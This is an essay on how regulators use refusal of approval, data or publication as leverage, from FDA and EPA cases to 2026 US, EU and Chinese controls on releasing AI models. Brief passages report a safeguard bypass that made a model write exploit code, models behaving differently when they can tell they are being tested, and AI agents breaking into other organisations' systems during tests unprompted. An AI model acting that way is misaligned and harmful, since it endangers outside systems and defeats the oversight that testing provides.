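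In an April 2026 talk, *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), an FDA official described how reviewers had caught another contractor. The peak level of the generic drug appeared to be nearly three times that of the original in one group of 30 volunteers, but only about a third of it in a second group of 56. Reviewers suspected that someone had switched the samples. Inspectors later found a notebook listing pairs of volunteers with almost identical results.

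Ren also lists the six contractors that the FDA has publicly named over data integrity since 2011, five in India and one in Houston. The FDA concluded that the latest, Raptim Research in Mumbai, had falsified laboratory data. It wrote that it had "no reason to believe" that any of the company's laboratory data of that kind were reliable, so it rejected all of them. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA has done the same to Mid-Link, a Chinese laboratory whose records showed several animals gaining exactly the same weight.

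Rejecting all of a contractor's work is harsh on customers whose studies were sound. But it gives the contractor a strong reason not to cheat, because it can lose its whole business over one set of false results.

### When compliance pays

A simple inequality describes the incentive. Let V be the value of approval to the firm, q the chance that a breach leads to refusal, and c the cost of complying. If honest research would win approval, a firm that complies gains V − c. A firm that breaks the rules saves c but gets approval only if it escapes refusal, so it gains (1 − q)V on average. Complying is better when V − c > (1 − q)V, which simplifies to:

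qV > c

If a drug is worth $300 million to its maker and compliance costs $6 million, the firm does better to comply whenever a breach has more than a 2% chance of leading to refusal. At 5%, for example, the expected loss from a breach is $15 million.

The threat of refusal works even against a firm that could never pay a large enough fine, because refusal takes away future income rather than present assets.

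Refusal deters less when the firm can repeat the rejected study. Suppose the firm in the example could do so at a total cost of $60 million, including lost sales. The expected loss from a breach would fall to $3 million, which is less than the firm would save by breaking the rules.

The inequality also assumes that honest research would succeed. If p is the chance of that, and a cheat gets approval unless caught, then complying pays only when:

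q > 1 − p + c/V

The value of q must exceed 12% when honest research has a 90% chance of success, and 52% when it has a 50% chance. The threat of refusal is therefore much better at deterring sloppy work on a good drug than faked results for a bad one. A firm with a bad drug has little to lose from refusal, because honest results would also lead to rejection. Deterring that firm takes prison sentences, lawsuits or its own conscience, which these formulas leave out.

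### The EPA and pesticide tests on people

The FDA rejects data mainly because it cannot trust them. The EPA also refuses some studies because of how companies treated the participants, even if the data are accurate.

The dispute began with a 1996 law on pesticide residues in food. To set a safe limit, the EPA usually starts from a dose that does not harm animals, divides it by ten in case people are more sensitive than animals, and divides it by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The new law added another factor of up to ten to protect children. A study on human volunteers could remove the first factor and allow a limit ten times higher. Several companies paid volunteers to swallow small doses of insecticide.

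In December 2001 the EPA said it would stop considering such studies while it worked out a policy. Pesticide makers sued, and in 2003 an appeals court overturned the moratorium because the agency had not followed the procedure for making a rule. Congress then ordered the EPA to write a rule.

The resulting rule took effect in 2006, and the EPA revised it in 2013. Companies may not deliberately expose children or pregnant or nursing women to a pesticide in research intended for the EPA, and the agency will not rely on such a study. Before starting any other study that deliberately exposes people, a company must submit its plan to the EPA, and an independent board reviews it. The agency also refuses older studies that were fundamentally unethical or fell seriously short of the standards of their time.

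The main objection is that refusing the results discards valid knowledge. Refusal cannot undo what happened to the volunteers, and the EPA may set a less accurate limit without the results. Someone may also repeat the experiment on new people. The agency had faced an extreme case in 1988, when its head barred staff studying phosgene, a poisonous gas used in industry, from using Nazi experiments on prisoners. Refusal could not deter the men responsible, so the case for it rested on not wanting to benefit from their crimes.

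Deterrence is a much better reason here because the pesticide industry is still active, and a company has less to gain from an unethical study if it cannot use the results to win a looser limit. The rule also partly answers the objection by letting the EPA use an otherwise unacceptable study if it is crucial to justifying stricter protection of the public. Removing the reward still means discarding accurate but unethical studies that support a looser limit.

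### Research outside the regulator's reach

Refusing research results has no effect on someone who never intends to apply for approval. The scientist who edited human embryos in 2018 was not trying to get a product approved. EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) apply only to studies that support, or are meant to support, an application. The FDA's good laboratory practice rules exclude basic exploratory research. A company can therefore learn a great deal in its own laboratory before either agency's rules apply.

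Even a company that wants approval only has to answer the questions the regulator asks. If Tonix applied to sell a vaccine based on its horsepox work, the FDA would have to decide whether the vaccine was safe for patients, not whether the published method might help someone make smallpox.

Research can also harm people before anyone applies for approval. In 2016 William Halford, an American scientist, injected about 20 people with an experimental herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without permission from the FDA or an ethics committee. His company, Rational Vaccines, hoped to develop the product. The FDA could refuse to consider the results, but that did not help the people he had already injected. Inside the United States a trial without permission is illegal, but the FDA may learn of it late. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a warning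 letter sent to an American company that had run such a trial. Medical journals add a separate check by requiring researchers to register trials before they start.

A regulator's approval does not guarantee that a trial is safe. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after receiving an experimental antibody in a trial that the British regulator had approved.

Inspectors also miss breaches. The GAO found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of about 1,400 that had tested pesticides for registration applications. At 70 a year, visiting all of them would take 20 years. By 2013 the programme had four inspectors. Most inspections took place after the EPA had made its decision. Over five years, the EPA did not deny or revoke any registrations because of an inspection, although it did make companies repeat some studies.

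Laboratories themselves complained about the lack of inspections, because many countries accept each other's safety data only from laboratories that the home government inspects. The FDA, by contrast, aims to visit each animal-testing laboratory about every two years. But an older GAO report, *Food Safety and Quality*, found that the agency had not checked the data behind 54% of the animal drugs it approved between 1985 and 1990.

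Regulators do not always act quickly when they find problems. The FDA inspected studies from Raptim between 2019 and 2023 but did not reject the company's data until March 2025, according to the FDA (2025). In 2011 it found serious problems at the Houston contractor Cetero Research, but left the affected drugs on the market while their makers submitted new evidence. About two years later it had finished reviewing only 21 of 53 submissions and would not name the drugs, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. The FDA called its handling prudent and scientifically sound.

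Regulators have good reason for such caution, because withdrawing a medicine can hurt the patients who rely on it. In the Synapse case, European countries could keep critical medicines on sale for up to two years while companies repeated the tests. The agency had no evidence that any of the products had harmed anyone. But a regulator that hesitates to withdraw a product has less power over its maker once the product is on sale than it had before.

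### The five tests applied to market approval

| Test | Drugs | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Absolute for lawful sale; none for research without a product | The same |
| Visibility | Good for declared human trials and submitted data, poor for early laboratory work | Good for submitted data, but inspectors visit few laboratories |
| Denial | The FDA can halt a trial or refuse approval; removing a drug already in use is harder | The EPA can refuse data or registration, but often asks for another study |
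| Timing | Before the first human dose in the United States; after most laboratory research | After most research, except planned tests on people |
| Reach | Any company that wants to sell in the United States, wherever it does its research | The same |

Refusal is a strong threat because a company earns almost nothing from an unapproved drug. It would be a much weaker threat to a company that could profit from a product without selling it.

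## Government approval to release an AI model

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI delayed a public launch at the government's request. Officials relied on an export rule and informal pressure because Congress had given them no procedure for approving models.

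### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

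Under the review, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom it can help officials choose. The public may wait longer, since this first release is limited to those partners.

The order states that it does not create any mandatory licence or permit for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the resulting weaknesses: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

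### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

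The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials often send such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

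The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds for the controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

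Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would give officials power over remote access, which suggests they did not already have it. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority.

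The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The episode is some evidence that a supplier with a stake in its customer won't always overlook a problem, though Amazon also competes with Anthropic and so has a reason to find fault.

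Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models for this reason, new releases would essentially stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company ran these tests itself, but it was right to test whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new.

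On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Although the dispute was over one technique, the company also publicly promised to give officials early access to future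 models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before the first dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). Axios described this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch.

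OpenAI began a preview the following day with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI followed the process but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

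An official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. The government had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

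A separate voluntary accord, which the president called "morally binding", followed on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to examine the auditors' reports. On 3 December, each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

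### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model. Because they do so in secret, the organisation says, they could favour one company over another, or give one political party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. It does not allege that the election example has happened, and it concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

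Some of the officials' own language supports the charge that the review is a licensing system. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). But a licensing system normally forbids acting without a licence, and a developer that skipped this review would break no law, though it would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" in a Chinese news report (Gao 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). She says a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

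A drug company knows what evidence the FDA requires and how long the agency has to respond, whereas Anthropic learned of the order against it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Some people suspected retaliation because the Defense Department had already declared the company a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it harder to attribute the policy to a grudge against one company, though it was a request rather than an order.

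Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair procedure. Developers would lose some freedom under such a law, but it would protect them from a sudden decision by a minister or official acting alone.

### Release rules in the European Union and China

The EU AI Act does not require approval before release. A developer takes on legal duties when it places a model on the European market, which includes offering access over the internet. Developers of models above the compute threshold also have the duties described in the section on chips and must report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

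A developer may have to give notice before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, and it must document how it trained the model and where the data came from. A company that plans to sell in Europe therefore has to keep records during training, much as a drug company keeps laboratory records for the FDA.

China comes closer to prior approval. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

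The technical standard behind the assessment, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), sets numerical tests:

- The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.
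- People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

The last requirement shows that a government can influence training by controlling release, because a developer that wants to register its service has to choose training data that meets the requirement. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a good result is little evidence of whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

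### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could not deploy them without taking part. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would give the government information about models but no general power to reject them.

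The Center for American Progress cites two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. It recommends a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the definitions would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

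A ban on development, unlike a rule about release, would apply to a model that never left the company. It would also be harder to enforce, because officials would have to find the forbidden work without seeing a product or an application for approval.

None of these bills has become law.

### Certified Safe: approval before training and before release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), mentioned in the previous section for its history of drug approval, sets out a complete approval system for AI. It would apply only to the largest projects and would require a developer to get permission twice:

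1. Before anything else, the regulator filters out projects that are safe enough to skip the process.
2. The developer applies for permission to begin a large training run.
3. If the regulator agrees, training goes ahead under continued scrutiny.
4. Experiments on the finished model have to show that it is safe.
5. The developer applies for permission to deploy it.
6. Monitoring continues after deployment.

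The two applications resemble those for testing a drug in people and then selling it, but the first permission matters more for AI than the comparison suggests. A drug company can learn a great deal about a molecule by testing it in animals before giving it to a person. An AI developer can make predictions from smaller models, but it can't test a model before training it.

Salvador identifies five main difficulties with requiring approval. A developer might deploy a model without permission. Someone has to specify what a model must achieve to be ready for release, and experiments on models have to be reliable. Safe models have to be filtered out before the approval process, and the process must not burden developers more than necessary.

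Reliable experiments may be the hardest of these to achieve. Drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, whereas testers of AI models are still developing their methods. A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and users may later find abilities that the testers missed. Anthropic says government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's researchers found another way to bypass them within days of the release. Since perfect safeguards are probably impossible, a regulator would have to decide how serious a bypass must be to justify refusing approval. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on what it lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

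The first application also depends on the regulator finding out about training runs, so it would need support from the controls on chips and cloud services described earlier.

### What refusal can take away

Unlike an unapproved drug, an AI model can be worth a great deal to a company that never releases it, because the company's own engineers and researchers can use it.

The inequality from the previous section shows the effect. Let S be the value of selling access to the model and U the value of using it internally, and assume that honest work would win approval. Let q again be the chance that a breach leads to refusal, and c the cost of complying. A developer that follows the rules gains S + U − c. One that breaks them gains (1 − q)S + U, because it keeps the internal value even if the regulator refuses. Complying is better when:

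qS > c

Internal use disappears from the inequality, so however valuable it becomes, it adds nothing to the regulator's threat. It can add to the cost of complying, though. If the rules delay training, the developer also loses some internal value, L, and the condition becomes:

qS > c + L

Suppose sales are worth $10 billion and complying with the rules directly costs $200 million. If the rules cause no delay, the developer does better to comply whenever a breach has more than a 2% chance of leading the government to refuse approval. If complying also slows research, at a cost of $1 billion, that chance must exceed 12%.

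The developer may also decide not to apply. A release brings in revenue, but it lets competitors test the model and perhaps distil it. If the expected sales are less than the cost of approval plus the losses to competitors, the developer will do better to keep the model to itself.

### How valuable internal use has become

METR's November 2026 assessment, described in the section on chips, is the best evidence that U is large, because it suggests that most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI's help with research. A developer moving at double the previous rate makes a year's progress in six months, which could be worth more than several months of sales.

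METR had access to internal data, so its estimate is more credible than one based on public releases. METR did not put a price on internal use, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to research that is harder to score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A government that relied on such reports could be months behind on a development that directly affects safety.

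For now, the ability to block sales gives a regulator considerable power. Anthropic needs revenue to pay for computing, so it could not survive on internal use alone. Delay is also expensive because new models quickly replace old ones. If a model earns its revenue evenly over six months, a 30-day ban costs the company about a sixth of it. But a company can keep selling its older models while it uses a banned one internally, as the June letter allowed Anthropic to do with its American staff. Google and Meta can also pay for research out of advertising revenue.

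Internal use has already proved dangerous. Gao reports that shortly before the August meeting at the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without being told to. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented a break-in that happened while the developer was still testing.

### Laws that apply inside the company

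California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that covers internal use. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must consider these risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state another way to learn of a problem.

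But the law does not let officials forbid internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The reports may still be useful because they show officials where to look and make it riskier for a company to give a false account.

The EU AI Act is less clear, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether its duties apply to a model that a company trains, uses for research and never sells. The duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. But the explanatory text at the start of the Act describes an exemption for some internal use, then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

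Export controls gave the American government a more direct power, perhaps by accident. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted part of the company's internal use until the exemption two weeks later. But an export rule applies according to nationality, which would have no bearing on a danger from the model itself.

The voluntary accord may cover more of what happens inside a company than any of these laws. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, its signatories agreed to announce by 31 December how they will monitor their models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and how they will stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor with access to internal records could notice a breach that a government test of the finished product would not reveal. But the companies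 choose and pay their auditors, as pesticide makers chose and paid IBT, and no law penalises them for a poor audit.

### Open weights

A government can still act after a model is released if the model runs on its developer's machines. Anthropic shut off Fable on the day it received the letter. If it had published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies, and anyone with enough skill could have removed the built-in safeguards. The European Commission's power to order a withdrawal has the same limit.

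This makes review before release more important for open-weight models, so the reported exemption in the American framework seems backwards. One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have also argued that open models increase competition and help people defend computer systems. A third argument is that American rules could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so the rules might only hold back American developers.

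The capability gap is a good reason to spend less time on weak models, but it does not justify exempting a model just because it is open. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would let most open models through and catch the exceptions, including any that are behind the frontier but still capable of serious harm. The European rules partly take this approach, since the duties for systemic risk still apply to open-weight models above the compute threshold.

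### The five tests applied to release approval

| Test | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | No legal need for approval; none at all for internal use | No approval needed, but duties apply to models on the market | Registration needed for many public services, not for internal use |
| Visibility | Early access if the developer cooperates; California receives summaries on internal use | Notification, training records and access to models on request | Test results and checks on training data for registered services |
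| Denial | An export letter stopped two models, on disputed legal grounds | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Officials can refuse registration |
| Timing | Before or soon after release, usually after training | Some duties during training; most restrictions after release | Before public release, with some influence on training data |
| Reach | Mainly American developers of closed models | Any developer that offers a model in Europe | Services for the public in China |

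Only a requirement like Salvador's first permission would make a developer seek approval before the model existed. Under the present rules, a company can finish training, start using the model and decide later whether to sell it. Its researchers may want to publish their findings, and the company may want to patent them or keep them secret.

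## Publication, secrecy and patents

Researchers usually want to publish their findings, so a journal can enforce a rule by refusing papers from anyone who broke it. A government can also forbid researchers to disclose a dangerous finding. A patent office can refuse a patent as a penalty or withhold it to keep an invention secret. These controls act on people who want to disclose something, so they have little effect on a company that prefers to keep its methods secret.

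### The medical journals' rule

A drug company could once run several trials of a medicine and publish only the favourable ones. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help children. A public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, already existed under a 1997 law, but according to the consumer group Public Citizen, the law required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions.

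In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would not publish unregistered trials. From July 2005 researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September. An acceptable register had to be free to read and run by a non-profit body, and *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at first. Each entry had to give the hypothesis, the main outcomes, the target number of participants and the source of funds, so that anyone could later compare the plan with the published paper.

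Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the register, counted 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in Japan also peaked around September. This timing supports the view that the journals' deadline caused the increase. Japanese registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years and did not climb rapidly until April 2009, when new government guidelines took effect.

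*Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that drug companies had at first resisted registration, fearing it would be a burden and stifle competition. They don't need a journal to get a drug approved, since the FDA examines the data itself, but they do need journals to persuade doctors to prescribe it. After the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 2000, the journal sold more than 900,000 reprints, most of them to Merck. The doctors who run trials also want papers for their own careers, and might refuse to work on a trial they could never publish. Registering a trial, by comparison, meant filling in a form. *A Question of Quality* (Ganguli) reports that universities, which depend most on publication, had the sharpest surge in registrations before the deadline.

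The journals found it easier to make companies register trials than to make them register properly. Companies left the main outcome blank for about a quarter of the trials they registered between May and October 2005. Editors did not always apply the rule either. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* found that many of the trials published by five psychiatry journals that had adopted the rule did not meet it. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest phase, with fines of up to $10,000 a day.

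Patent offices have occasionally used refusal in a similar way. European law bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend morality. In 2008 the European Patent Office relied on this to reject an application covering James Thomson's embryonic stem cells, because making them had required destroying embryos. Stem cell research continued. Refusing a patent also leaves competitors free to use the method, which can make a disputed technique cheaper for everyone else.

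### Research that is secret from the start

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous findings secret without any law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts the episode as part of a legal analysis of how the American government might restrict AI research.

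Normally the American government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act is an exception. It treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or on the production of their fissile material, as "Restricted Data", whoever produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because no official has to classify it first. Anyone who reveals it in order to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for life.

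The Act also bars patents on inventions useful solely in nuclear weapons. A private inventor can ask the government for an award instead, but cannot own the design or license it. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the Act's secrecy rules to a laser method of enriching uranium that Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed. This was a rare use of the Act against a company's own research.

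The courts have hardly tested these rules. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. Even if the article was accurate, a reader would still have needed fissile material to build a bomb, and a licence to possess it.

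### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field of technology. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects to disclosure, the office issues an order that forbids the inventor to reveal the invention and withholds the patent. The agency reviews the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. Anyone who breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years. To stop inventors from avoiding the system, the law also requires anyone seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States to get a licence before filing abroad, unless six months have passed since the American application.

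The number of secrecy orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the Patent Office. Most concern inventions that the government owned or paid for. The rest, known as "John Doe" orders, cover purely private inventions, and the office has typically issued no more than a few dozen new ones a year.

The patent office can examine an invention only if someone applies for a patent on it. The Act therefore covers companies that seek patents, but not those that use their inventions in secret.

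### The influenza papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It could not compel them to do so. Nobody had a system for deciding which scientists should receive the missing details. Those details might also have needed a licence to be sent abroad, because American export rules exempt basic research only when it is published openly.

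In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within about three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one.

The board saw the papers only after the viruses had been made and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause such experiments while governments considered the risks, and the pause lasted a year. It delayed new work, which no decision about the papers could do, but it depended on the agreement of a small number of laboratories.

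### Cryptography from 1976 to 2000

The longest American attempt to restrain a field of research concerned cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described how two people who had never met could exchange secret messages. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had faced little competition from American universities.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that scientists who presented cryptography research to foreigners might be breaking arms export law. Two students of Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, were due to present papers at a conference that October. On a Stanford lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

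The government tried several other levers over the next decade:

- **Secrecy orders.** In 1978 George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, and Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, received orders covering their encryption devices. Both men went to the press, and the government lifted the orders within months.
- **Grants.** In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA code, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of his work in place of the National Science Foundation. He feared that the agency would control what he published, and refused. The foundation then funded the work itself.
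- **Voluntary review.** From 1981 academics could send papers to the NSA for comment before publishing them. They were free to ignore the reply.

In 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists who had already presented their work at conferences in several countries. The order required them to warn every American who had seen the work. Officials withdrew the order within days.

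By the 1990s the dispute was about software. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, though it did not extend the ruling to object code, the form that a machine runs. The court then withdrew its decision to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the export rules, so the case never produced a binding precedent.

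The controls failed partly because cryptographers needed little equipment and partly because most academic cryptographers wanted to publish. Secrecy did not prevent independent discovery either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out public-key encryption by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA discovered it without their help.

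### What AI developers still publish

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Companies have since become more guarded. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

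The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The scores are only roughly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions, but the recent decline is consistent with the companies' conduct.

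Frontier developers still publish safety research, test results and scientific discoveries made with their models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published findings about lattice-based encryption, a leading type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Such a paper shows what a model can do without revealing to competitors how to train it.

AI companies differ widely in how much they patent. In its count of generative AI patents from 2014 to 2023, the World Intellectual Property Organization found 2,074 inventions from the Chinese company Tencent and 443 from Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI appeared to have filed no applications before 2023. It has since obtained some patents and says it will use them only defensively.

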